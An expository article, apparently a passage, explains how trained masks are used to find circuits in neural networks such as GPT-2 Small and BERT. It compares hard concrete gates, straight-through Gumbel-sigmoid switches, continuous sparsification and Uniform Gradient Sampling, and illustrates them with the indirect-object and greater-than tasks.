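# Learned masks for finding circuits in neural networks

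## What a circuit mask is and what problem it solves

A circuit mask is a list of numbers, one for each part of a trained neural network, in which 1 keeps the part and 0 removes it. Researchers use masks to find circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that can by themselves reproduce what the network does on a chosen task. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Most of it concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it concerns a single transformer, GPT-2 Small, from 2019. With 117 million parameters, GPT-2 Small is tiny by present standards, so repeated experiments on it take little compute.

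A person could write a mask by hand, but there are far too many possible masks to try them all, so a learned mask comes from gradient descent, the same procedure that trains the network.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each token position then carries a running sum, which the network's components read and add their results to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, work on each position separately. The model converts the final sum into logits, one score per token in its vocabulary, which give the probabilities for the next token.

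The stream itself does nothing except add. So the output of component *i* depends on earlier components only through a sum:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j<i} y_j\Big)$$

Here $y_0$ is the embedded input and $y_j$ is the output of an earlier component. Because the input to component *i* is a sum of these terms, we can draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and each term $y_j$ as an edge from *j* to *i*. For example, the output of a head in layer 2 is a separate term in the input to the MLP block in layer 9. An experimenter can therefore change that term for this block without changing it for any other component, even though the architecture has no dedicated connection between the head and the block.

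GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives each head three separate inputs from the residual stream: the query and key, which determine where the head attends, and the value, which determines what it copies from there. Counted this way, the model has 32,491 edges, of which 31,320 run into heads, 1,014 into MLP blocks and 157 into the final output. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives the same total.

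### What it means to remove an edge

The standard test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such prompts, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Its mean logit difference (the right name's score minus the wrong name's) was 3.56.

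Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour by hand to 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and a second group steers later heads away from "John". Those later heads, called name movers, copy the remaining name.

One way to test whether the edge from one of the steering heads to one of the name movers matters is to delete its term by setting it to zero. Removing a part by replacing its output with something else is called ablation. Zero is the crudest replacement, and it is arbitrary because later components may rely on a head's average output as a rough constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeros and used averages instead.

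Most automated methods take the replacement from a counterfactual input, a slightly changed prompt that calls for a different answer. For IOI it can be "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". The sentence has the same structure, but no name repeats, and the model assigns about equal probability to "Mary" and "John". The experimenter runs the model on this prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the original prompt with the removed edge carrying its stored "Sally" value. The name mover still receives the kind of signal it normally receives, but without the information that John appeared twice.

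The choice of counterfactual affects which components a circuit needs. Both prompts mention Mary and John, and both call for a name at the end. A component that only detects that a name comes next gives much the same output in both runs, so a circuit can leave it out without performing worse. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) hold in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the task.

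A second common task is Greater-Than, from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. The measure is the probability it puts on valid end years minus the probability on invalid ones, and GPT-2 Small averages 81.7%. In the counterfactual prompt, the start year ends in 01, which removes the information about 32. Feeding counterfactual activations to everything outside the circuit, which had been found by hand, lowered the measure only to 72.7%. Corrupting the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone lowered it to −36.6%.

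### The search problem

A mask does this for all edges at once. Write $z_{ji}$ for the mask value of the edge from *j* to *i*, and $\tilde{y}_j$ for the output of component *j* on the counterfactual input. Component *i* then receives

$$\sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

with the embedding counted among the terms. If every $z$ is 1, this is the ordinary run of the model. If every $z$ is 0, it is the counterfactual run. In between, $y_j$ is whatever component *j* outputs in the current, partly altered run, so the effects of a removal travel downstream.

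The two things to ask of a circuit are that it be faithful and that it be small. Faithfulness is how closely its output matches the full model's on the task, and there is more than one way to put a number on it. One is the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, which is zero when they agree exactly. Another, which Mueller and colleagues use, rescales a task score *m* such as the logit difference:

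$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

If the full model scores 3.56 on IOI and the empty circuit scores 0, a circuit that scores 2.67 has a faithfulness of 0.75. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right name less likely, and a circuit without them may do the task better than the model does, which makes it a worse description of the model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both for finding the parts that help with the task and for finding all the parts that matter to it.

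Sparsity measures smallness: it is the share of edges removed, so a circuit at 99% sparsity keeps 1% of them. With both terms in place, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the problem as

$$\min_{C} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\Big[ D\big(p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_C(y \mid x, \tilde{x})\big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad 1 - \frac{|C|}{|G|} \ge c$$

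The goal is to find, among all subsets *C* of the model's edges *G* that reach the required sparsity *c*, the one whose output stays closest to the full model's, averaged over pairs of original prompts *x* and counterfactual prompts $\tilde{x}$. *D* measures the difference between the two outputs and is usually the KL divergence.

There are too many possible circuits to try them all. Each edge is either in the circuit or out of it, so GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges have 2 to the power 32,491 subsets, a number with 9,781 digits. Even the number of subsets containing exactly 1% of the edges is almost 800 digits long. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies circuit finding using complexity theory. Proofs in this line of work show that even approximate answers to some basic circuit-finding questions are infeasible to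 compute in general. These proofs concern the worst case, so they don't rule out methods that do well on the networks people actually train.

Measuring the effect of each of the 32,491 edges separately and keeping the largest can miss important edges, because parts of a network can compensate for each other. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers, heads that take over copying "Mary" only when the regular name movers are removed. They also removed the MLP blocks one at a time and found that the model could still do the task without any one of them except the first. When they removed all the later blocks together, the model could not do the task at all. Because the effect of removing one component depends on which others are present, a complete causal account of *n* components takes $2^n$ runs of the model, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution*.

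### Two ways to shorten the search

Greedy search makes one decision at a time instead of comparing whole subsets. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it removes incoming edges one at a time, running the model after each removal to check how much the KL divergence from the full model has grown. If the growth is below a threshold, the edge stays out; otherwise ACDC restores it. On the Greater-Than task, this left 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC has to test every edge, and a 13-billion-parameter model such as CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million. Each test accounts for earlier removals, but ACDC never revisits a decision, so the order of testing can matter. If two edges are interchangeable, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other,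 which does no harm unless keeping the first would have allowed it to remove more edges overall.

Attribution estimates the effect of removing each edge instead of testing it. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores each edge by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by the gradient of the task measure with respect to that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges, and the user keeps the top *k*. The estimate is a linear approximation and can be poor. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov improved the estimate with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several blends of the two prompts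 (five in their experiments). But even a perfect estimate would only give the effect of removing one edge while all the others stay. Two edges that substitute for each other can both score near zero, in which case the user drops both from the circuit.

### Training the switches

The third way is to keep the original problem, with all its interactions, and make it smooth enough for gradient descent. The user freezes the network's weights and lets each mask value $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, so that an edge can carry, say, 70% of its original activation and 30% of the counterfactual one. Training then adjusts only the mask, to minimise

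$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde{x})}\big[ D(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_z) \big] + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of parts kept})$$

The first term is the behaviour loss. The second, known as an L0 penalty, adds a fixed amount λ for every part that stays. An edge survives if removing it would increase the behaviour loss by more than λ. The number of parts kept has no useful gradient, so most methods draw the switches from the hard concrete distribution, which often gives values of exactly 0 or 1, and penalise the expected number instead. After training, the user rounds each value to 0 or 1, and the parts with a value of 1 form the circuit.

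The two edges that back each other up both start with their switches open. The gradient of the behaviour loss is then nearly zero for each switch, as it is in attribution, so the penalty begins to close both. As they close together, the behaviour gets worse and the gradient grows, which can push one of them open again. This happens because each switch's gradient depends on the current settings of all the others. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) says optimisation methods tend to beat heuristic ones because they choose edges jointly in this way.

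Arora and colleagues list the usual complaints about learned masks: they need a lot of tuning, training can be unstable, and getting a circuit of a different size normally requires training another mask, whereas a single ranking of edges gives circuits of every size.

The idea came from work on compression. To make networks smaller and faster, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, trained gates together with the weights under a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, moved the gates from weights to whole attention heads in a translation model. Pruning 38 of the model's 48 encoder heads on an English–Russian dataset lowered BLEU, the usual score for translation quality, by only 0.15. Heads with recognisable functions, such as tracking syntax, were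 the last to be pruned.

But Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed, so a surviving head could have picked up work from a pruned one. That is useful for compression, but it confounds any attempt to learn how the original network did the task, so circuit masks leave the weights frozen. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains that the goals differ too, since compression tries to preserve a model's overall performance and circuit discovery tries to preserve a single behaviour.

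Anyone who trains a circuit mask has a series of choices to make:

1. how to make an on-or-off switch trainable by gradient descent;
2. what to attach the switches to: neurons and attention heads, the connections between components, individual weights, or else inputs, hidden states and learned features;
3. which behaviour the circuit should match, and what replaces the parts it leaves out;
4. how large the circuit should be;
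5. which signs of failed training to look for;
6. how to test whether the mechanism was already in the network or whether training the mask built it;
7. whether greedy search or attribution would serve better;
8. how much to conclude from the circuit that comes out.

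## Making an on-or-off choice trainable by gradient descent

Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work with a strict on-or-off switch. Suppose each edge has a trainable parameter *s*, and its mask value is 1 when *s* is above zero and 0 otherwise. Moving *s* from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the mask value at 1 and the loss unchanged, so the gradient is zero. The same is true everywhere except at *s* = 0, where the mask value jumps and the gradient doesn't exist, so training would never move *s*.

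One way to get a smooth problem is to replace each switch with a biased coin. Edge *k* is open with probability $\theta_k$, independently of the others, and training minimises the average loss over all the circuits that the coins could produce. Each circuit is still all-or-nothing, but the average changes smoothly with the probabilities. The size penalty becomes easy, because the expected number of open switches is just the sum of the probabilities. For the behaviour loss *L*, Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write out the gradient:

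$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[L]}{\partial \theta_k} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(\text{edge } k \text{ kept}) - L(\text{edge } k \text{ removed})\,\big]$$

The average is taken over prompts and random settings of all the other edges. So the ideal gradient for a switch is the effect of removing its edge completely, given the circuits that are currently likely. Measuring this directly takes an extra run of the model for every edge, or 32,491 runs for one training step on GPT-2 Small.

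A standard shortcut called REINFORCE needs only one run. It draws a circuit, measures the loss, and adjusts each switch's probability based on that loss and whether the switch was on or off. The resulting gradient estimate is right on average but very noisy, which is why Louizos and colleagues decided against it. Li and Janson tried an equivalent estimator on edges and got poor results. Most of the variation in the loss came from which of the thousands of other edges happened to be open, and this obscured the effect of any single edge.

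The methods that work get more information from each run by using backpropagation to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every edge's mask value at once. Each derivative describes the effect of a small change in a mask value, but the choice is between 0 and 1. The methods differ mainly in how they deal with this mismatch.

### A sigmoid value with an L1 penalty

The simplest approach is deterministic. It sets each mask value to $m = \sigma(s)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The forward pass uses these soft values throughout. The training loss includes $\lambda$ times the sum of the mask values. This is an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each mask value, whereas an L0 penalty is the same for every nonzero value.

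Because the L1 penalty is proportional to the mask value, partly masking an edge can give a lower total loss than keeping or removing it. In a toy example, a mask value of *m* adds $c(1-m)^2$ to the behaviour loss, so removing the edge completely adds *c*. With an L1 penalty of $\lambda m$, the total is lowest at $m = 1 - \lambda/2c$. Let λ be 0.2. If *c* is 0.25, removing the edge adds more to the loss than the L0 penalty for keeping it, so an L0 penalty would leave *m* at 1, but the L1 penalty reduces it to 0.6. If *c* is 0.15, an L0 penalty would remove the edge, while the L1 penalty leaves *m* at about 0.33. Rounding these values at the end gives a circuit that was never run during training. Li and Janson expect direct optimisation of soft mask values to get stuck in this way, with each value at its best magnitude and few edges clearly in or out.

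In statistics, L1 penalties produce exact zeros. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) explains why they don't under ordinary gradient descent. The lasso, the classic L1 method, has an update step that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. Ordinary gradient descent has no such step, so it only makes them small. A sigmoid can't reach zero in any case.

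### The hard concrete distribution

The hard concrete distribution, invented by Louizos and colleagues, reintroduces randomness. Its samples are often exactly 0 or 1 and otherwise fall in between. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) used it to find subnetworks of BERT, an early language model, with the model's weights frozen. Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning applies it to edges.

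In the notation of Cao and colleagues, each switch has a trainable parameter θ, and all switches share a fixed temperature β. At every training step, the program draws a mask value *Z* as follows:

1. Draw a number *U* uniformly between 0 and 1, and turn it into the noise term $\log\frac{U}{1-U}$. This is negative when *U* is below one half and positive when it is above.
2. Add θ, divide by the temperature, and apply the sigmoid: $S = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\frac{U}{1-U} + \theta\big)\Big)$.
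3. Stretch the result from the interval (0, 1) to the slightly wider interval (−0.1, 1.1), which gives $1.2\,S - 0.1$.
4. Clamp it, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.

Suppose θ is 0 and β is 2/3, the temperature that Louizos and colleagues used. A draw of *U* = 0.3 gives *S* = 0.22 and a mask value of 0.16, so the edge carries 16% of its original activation and 84% of the replacement. A draw of *U* = 0.1 gives *S* = 0.036, which the stretch moves to −0.057 and the clamp then raises to exactly 0.

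The last two steps make the distribution "hard" by turning every value of *S* below 1/12 into exactly 0 and every value above 11/12 into exactly 1. Without them, it is the plain concrete distribution, whose values come close to 0 and 1 but never reach them.

This also gives the L0 penalty in closed form. The switch is non-zero whenever *S* is above 1/12, and the chance of that depends only on θ:

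$$P(Z \neq 0) = \sigma\Big(\theta - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\Big)$$

Here γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1 are the ends of the stretched interval. At β = 2/3 the formula comes to $\sigma(\theta + 1.6)$. The expected number of open switches is the sum of these probabilities, so the penalty has an exact gradient and needs no sampling. By symmetry, the chance of landing on exactly 1 is $\sigma(\theta - 1.6)$. Three parameter values show how the switch behaves:

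| Parameter θ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 | Chance of being non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The last column shows why this penalty avoids the half-open switches of the L1 method. A switch at θ = 0 is half open on average but already incurs 83% of the maximum penalty. Opening it almost completely, at θ = 3, raises the penalty only to 99%. Since keeping a switch half open reduces the penalty so little, an edge worth keeping at all is usually worth opening fully. Bagrow and Bongard mistakenly give the same formula as the gate's expected value. At θ = 0 the expected value is 0.5, while the probability that the gate is non-zero is 0.83.

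The behaviour loss sends a gradient to θ only when the draw falls between 0 and 1, because a clamped value doesn't respond to a small change in θ. At θ = 3 or θ = −3, about one draw in five falls in this range. A nearly closed switch can therefore still reopen, but when θ is very negative the chance becomes negligible and the switch is stuck in practice. Louizos and colleagues and Cao and colleagues draw only one set of noise per training step, which saves compute but makes the gradients noisier.

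After training, Louizos and colleagues remove the noise by replacing the random switch with $1.2\,\sigma(\theta) - 0.1$, clamped as before. This is exactly 0 when θ is below −2.4, exactly 1 when θ is above 2.4, and between 0 and 1 otherwise. Intermediate values are fine for compression, but a circuit needs strict zeros and ones, so the user still has to choose a threshold for the remaining switches.

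Papers differ in how they write the parameter and the temperature, which matters when comparing them or copying settings between them. Louizos and colleagues write the parameter as log α, so their α = 1 is θ = 0 in the table. Bagrow and Bongard write the parameter itself as α and call the temperature τ. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the hard concrete without a temperature, which amounts to setting it to 1. With the same stretch, a switch at θ = 0 then lands on exactly 0 8% of the time instead of 17%. If a formula divides only the noise by the temperature, and not θ, a switch at θ = −3 would be non-zero 40% of the time, twice as often as in the table.

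The penalty strength λ needs the same care. Louizos and colleagues add up the probabilities, while Cao and colleagues divide that sum by the number of switches, so the same λ penalizes each switch far less in Cao and colleagues' version.

### The Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through estimator

Soft mask values in the forward pass are risky when the aim is to explain a network, because they may change the function it computes. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) raised this concern in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, where they trained masks on the individual weights of frozen networks. They argue that if a mask can multiply a weight by any number, training can rescale the weights, so they wanted every forward pass to use only zeros and ones.

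Their switch starts from a trainable parameter *l*, called a logit, and two uniform random numbers:

$$s = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(l - \log\frac{\log U_1}{\log U_2}\Big)\Big)$$

This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. Its noise has the same distribution as the noise in the second step of the hard concrete, so *s* behaves just like *S*, even though the two steps look different. The program then rounds *s* to 1 if it is above 0.5 and to 0 otherwise, instead of stretching and clamping it.

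Rounding brings back the original problem, since its gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator gets around this by rounding in the forward pass and ignoring the rounding in the backward pass. In code, this takes one line:

$$b = \big[\mathbb{1}_{s > 0.5} - s\big]_{\text{stop}} + s$$

The software treats the bracketed expression as a constant when it computes gradients. If *s* is 0.7, the forward pass gives (1 − 0.7) + 0.7 = 1. In the backward pass, only the final *s* contributes to the gradient, so the software differentiates the switch as if it were soft.

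Csordás and colleagues prove that the switch equals 1 with probability exactly $\sigma(l)$ at any temperature. This is because *s* is above 0.5 whenever the logit plus the noise is positive, and dividing that sum by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign. At a logit of −3, the switch is open 5% of the time, compared with 20% for a hard concrete switch with the same parameter value.

The temperature τ doesn't affect which circuits are sampled for given logits, but it does affect how the logits learn. The gradient of *s* with respect to the logit is $s(1-s)/\tau$, and *s* itself depends on τ, so at a low temperature nearly all of the gradient comes from the few draws that fall close to the rounding threshold. The paper therefore isn't quite right that the temperature hardly matters, a conclusion it bases on the claim that τ only rescales the gradient and the optimiser corrects for that.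 It sets τ to 1.

In their set-up, each weight starts with a 0.9 chance of staying. They usually draw four to eight masks per batch and apply each to a different part of the batch, which makes the gradient less noisy. Their penalty is a multiple of the sum of the logits, so it pushes every logit down equally hard, however low it already is. After training, they keep the weights with a probability above one half. They report that this threshold is safe because the trained probabilities gather near 0 and 1.

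The method's gradient is biased, as Louizos and colleagues point out. The toy edge from earlier shows how the bias arises. With *c* = 1, removing the edge raises the loss by 1, so the correct gradient with respect to the probability of keeping it is −1. But a hard forward pass can measure the slope of $(1-m)^2$ at only two points: 0 when the switch is open ($m = 1$) and −2 when it is closed ($m = 0$). If the switch is open 90% of the time, the measured slopes average −0.2, a fifth of the correct value, so the estimator badly understates how much this edge matters.

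Csordás and colleagues answer that the errors at least don't build up through the layers, because each path that a gradient takes back to a mask parameter passes through only one rounding step. The same is true of masks on edges, as long as each switch depends only on its own parameter. To check whether the randomness changes the outcome, they also trained pairs of masks on the same image classifiers and tasks. Of the weights included in at least one mask of a pair, 93% were in both. This suggests that the method is consistent, but the test wouldn't reveal a bias that affects both runs in the same way.

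The estimator is now common in circuit discovery. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) uses it in DiscoGP, which trains masks on a language model's weights and edges together. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* uses straight-through masks on edges alone, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to models that process sound.

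### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, point out two drawbacks of random switches. The network's output can change sharply from one forward pass to the next because the noise is different, and the final mask has no noise, so the resulting circuit isn't quite the one that training optimised. They also cite a report that the hard concrete method couldn't prune a residual network, a common type of image classifier, without reducing its accuracy to chance. Louizos and colleagues got better results with wide residual networks, where the error on a standard image test fell slightly, from 3.89% to 3.83%. All of these experiments trained the weights along with the gates, so they are only indirect evidence about masks on a frozen network.

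Continuous sparsification does without noise. It goes back to the plain sigmoid but makes it steeper as training proceeds:

$$m = \sigma(\beta s)$$

At β = 1 this is the ordinary soft mask. As β grows, the curve approaches the strict step from 0 to 1. Here β is an *inverse* temperature, so increasing it sharpens the switch, which is the opposite of its effect in the hard concrete formula.

Savarese and colleagues raise β exponentially during training, from 1 to a final value such as 500. Suppose a switch's parameter stays at *s* = 0.1. Its mask value is 0.52 at the start, 0.90 midway through training, when β is about 22, and practically 1 by the end. A switch at *s* = −0.1 goes from 0.48 to 0.10 to practically 0. The penalty is still the sum of the mask values. This is the L1 penalty early in training, when the switches are half open, but it becomes a count of the open switches as the values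 approach 0 and 1. At the end, the program keeps only the parts with a positive *s*, which guarantees a strict mask.

The method is deterministic, and its mask starts soft and ends nearly binary, so rounding it after training changes almost nothing. Its weak point is that most switches can no longer move between on and off once β is large, because a steep sigmoid is flat nearly everywhere and gives them hardly any gradient. For this reason, when Savarese and colleagues train in several rounds, they reset β to 1 at the start of each round. The method also doesn't directly control how many parts are kept, unlike the sigmoid top-k mask, a deterministic alternative that fixes the number in advance.

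Huang and colleagues recently renewed the case against random switches, this time for language models with frozen weights. They found that sampling noise slows training and that changing to a fixed mask can hurt performance. Their method is deterministic and uses two functions of the same parameter. The forward pass multiplies each component by its parameter, or by zero if the parameter is negative. The penalty uses a score between 0 and 1, computed by a function that gets sharper during training, and a further term pushes the score toward 0 or 1. On models of up to 32 billion parameters, they removed 20% of the structure they were pruning, and performance fell by as little as 1%.

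That result is useful for compression, but it doesn't carry over directly to circuits. Circuit masks often remove 95% or more of the edges. More importantly, this method's forward pass can scale a component up as well as down, because the multiplier can exceed 1. Huang and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives training more freedom, but for circuit discovery it is the rescaling that Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out.

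Researchers can compare the two main approaches, hard concrete masks and continuous sparsification, using *NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), a software library that applies either one to the weights or neurons of frozen models.

### Uniform Gradient Sampling

Uniform Gradient Sampling (UGS), by Li and Janson, goes back to the ideal gradient for a biased coin, the effect of removing an edge completely, and tries to estimate it as directly as possible. Each edge has a probability $\theta_k$ of belonging to the circuit. (The trainable parameter behind it can be any number, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability.) At each draw, the mask value $\alpha_k$ follows a three-way rule:

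$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } \theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}w_k \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - \theta_k - \tfrac{1}{2}w_k \\ \text{uniform between 0 and 1} & \text{with probability } w_k \end{cases} \qquad w_k = \theta_k(1-\theta_k)$$

In UGS, an edge is soft less often the closer its probability is to 0 or 1. An edge with a probability of 0.5 is soft in 25% of draws, open in 37.5% and closed in 37.5%. At a probability of 0.9, it is soft in only 9% of draws, open in 85.5% and closed in 5.5%. The forward pass is therefore random and uses mostly hard values, with some soft ones.

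The soft draws supply all the information about an edge, and the reason they are uniform comes from basic calculus. The difference between the loss with the edge and the loss without it equals the slope of the loss added up over the whole way from 0 to 1:

$$L(1) - L(0) = \int_0^1 \frac{dL}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

The right-hand side is also the average slope at a point chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. The slope at one random point is therefore an estimate of the full removal effect that is correct on average, however curved the loss is between 0 and 1. For the toy edge with *c* = 1, the slope at α is $-2(1-\alpha)$. This is zero when the edge is fully open, so a method that used only the slope there would rate the edge as useless. The average over all values of α is −1, which is the correct effect. UGS uses this average as the gradient for the edge's probability and ignores the draws in which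 the edge was fully open or closed. The penalty then adds a gradient of roughly λ in the opposite direction.

The argument is exact when one edge is soft and all the others are strictly on or off. Testing edges one at a time would require 32,491 runs again, so UGS lets many edges be soft in the same run. Its main approximation is to assume that these edges don't affect each other much. Making an edge soft more often makes its own estimate less noisy but worsens the estimates for all the others. Li and Janson derive the form $\theta_k(1-\theta_k)$ for $w_k$ from this trade-off under simplifying assumptions. They also tried a version that accounted for how noisy each edge's gradient was, but it did no better. The soft draws take equal shares from the open and closed cases, which keeps the average mask value at $\theta_k$.

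A typical batch of 60 contains five prompts, each repeated twelve times with different random masks to reduce the noise further. All edges start at the same probability, 0.73, because random starting values led to worse circuits.

In practice the three-way rule needs only one uniform random number *U* per edge:

$$\alpha_k = \min\Big(1, \max\Big(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\theta_k - U}{w_k}\Big)\Big)$$

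Written this way, UGS resembles the hard concrete distribution, since both clamp a random quantity so that it often lands on 0 or 1. Li and Janson think this likeness explains why the hard concrete works. Louizos and colleagues justified it as a smooth version of the L0 penalty, but Li and Janson think it matters more that it measures slopes at partly open values, which gives a rough estimate of the full removal effect. The estimate is rough because the partly open values of a hard concrete switch aren't uniformly distributed. They cluster towards 0 or 1 depending on θ, so some parts of the range count for more than others.

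In Li and Janson's experiments, all but a handful of UGS parameters finished far from zero, so the exact threshold for keeping an edge made little difference. With the hard concrete, many parameters were still close to zero after 10,000 batches, so the choice of threshold mattered more.

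## Masking neurons and attention heads

Any of these switches can also be applied to a whole component instead of a single edge. This gives a node mask, which is equivalent to an edge mask in which all the edges leaving a component share one value. For GPT-2 Small, a node mask needs 156 switches, one for each attention head and MLP block, while an edge mask needs 32,491. Because node masks use so few switches per component, researchers can go finer and give each neuron its own switch, where a neuron is a single number in the vector that a layer computes.

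### Subnetwork probing

Cao and colleagues' method, subnetwork probing, came out of a debate about probes. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict them from the model's internal activations. High accuracy suggests that the model has the information, but a powerful probe can learn the task itself, which makes its accuracy weak evidence about the model. A linear probe is less able to learn the task itself, but it misses anything the model encodes non-linearly.

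Cao and colleagues removed parts of the model instead of adding a classifier with many parameters. They used hard concrete switches that could set parts of a frozen 110-million-parameter BERT to zero. In the main experiments, each switch controlled one neuron. They trained a simple output layer along with the mask to turn BERT's final vectors into labels.

They tried this on part-of-speech tagging, dependency parsing (finding the grammatical relations between words) and named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations). For comparison, they trained a conventional probe, an MLP with one hidden layer. As a control, they repeated everything on two altered copies of BERT. One kept its trained word embeddings but had random weights in its encoder, the 12 transformer layers above the embeddings. The other had random weights throughout. A random encoder has learned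 nothing about language, so a good score with one has to come from the embeddings or from training the probe.

| Task | Probe | Pre-trained BERT | Random encoder | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Tagging | MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing | MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
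| Named entities | MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The result is clearest for parsing, where the subnetwork's score falls by almost 33 points when the encoder is random, so most of what the mask found came from BERT's training. The tagging score falls by only 6 points, because a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself and the control keeps the embeddings. The tagging score of 93.4 is therefore much weaker evidence about the encoder than it would seem without the control.

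The paper also concludes that subnetworks are worse than MLP probes at learning a task on their own, but its results support this less consistently. With a random encoder, the two probes score within about a point of each other on all three tasks. On the fully random model, the subnetwork does slightly better at tagging. The only large difference is in named entities on the fully random model, where the subnetwork scores 30.8 and the MLP probe 53.3. The subnetwork's main advantage is that it finds more in the pre-trained model.

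A second comparison measured how much information each probe could hold. A mask value is 0 or 1 and takes one bit, while an MLP weight is a real number, for which the paper allows between 1 and 32 bits. To vary the size of the mask, Cao and colleagues let one mask value cover anything from a single weight to a whole weight matrix. BERT's encoder has 72 matrices, so the smallest mask had 72 bits. It still gave high accuracy on tagging and parsing, whereas the MLP probe's accuracy dropped sharply at around 20,000 bits. Because 72 bits are too few to encode the rules of English grammar, the mask can't have learned much of the task. However, the count leaves out the output layer, which is trained with either probe and can also learn something.

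The mask also shows where in the network a task's weights lie. Cao and colleagues used the strongest penalty that kept accuracy within 10% of a fully fine-tuned BERT, then counted the attention weights left in each layer. The weights for tagging were in the lowest layers, those for parsing were higher, and those for named entities were higher still. Earlier researchers had found the same order by training a separate classifier on each layer. In the model with a random encoder, the surviving weights were spread evenly across the layers, so the order isn't a by-product of the masking procedure.

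The penalty can also be too strong for the control to work. At the highest setting, 125 times the one used for the table, pre-trained BERT scored below the model with the random encoder on tagging (84.9 against 86.1) and on named entities (50.7 against 57.6). Too little of the network was left for the masked model to use what BERT had learned.

A subnetwork can behave very differently from the full model. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". On new sentences where such a phrase modified an indirect object ("gave the girl in the room a hat"), the models averaged 47.0%. Kumon and Yanaka then trained masks on some of the new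 sentences, and the resulting subnetworks scored 91.4% on the rest. They also erased information about syntax from the activations, and concluded that the subnetworks relied partly on a method that doesn't use syntax.

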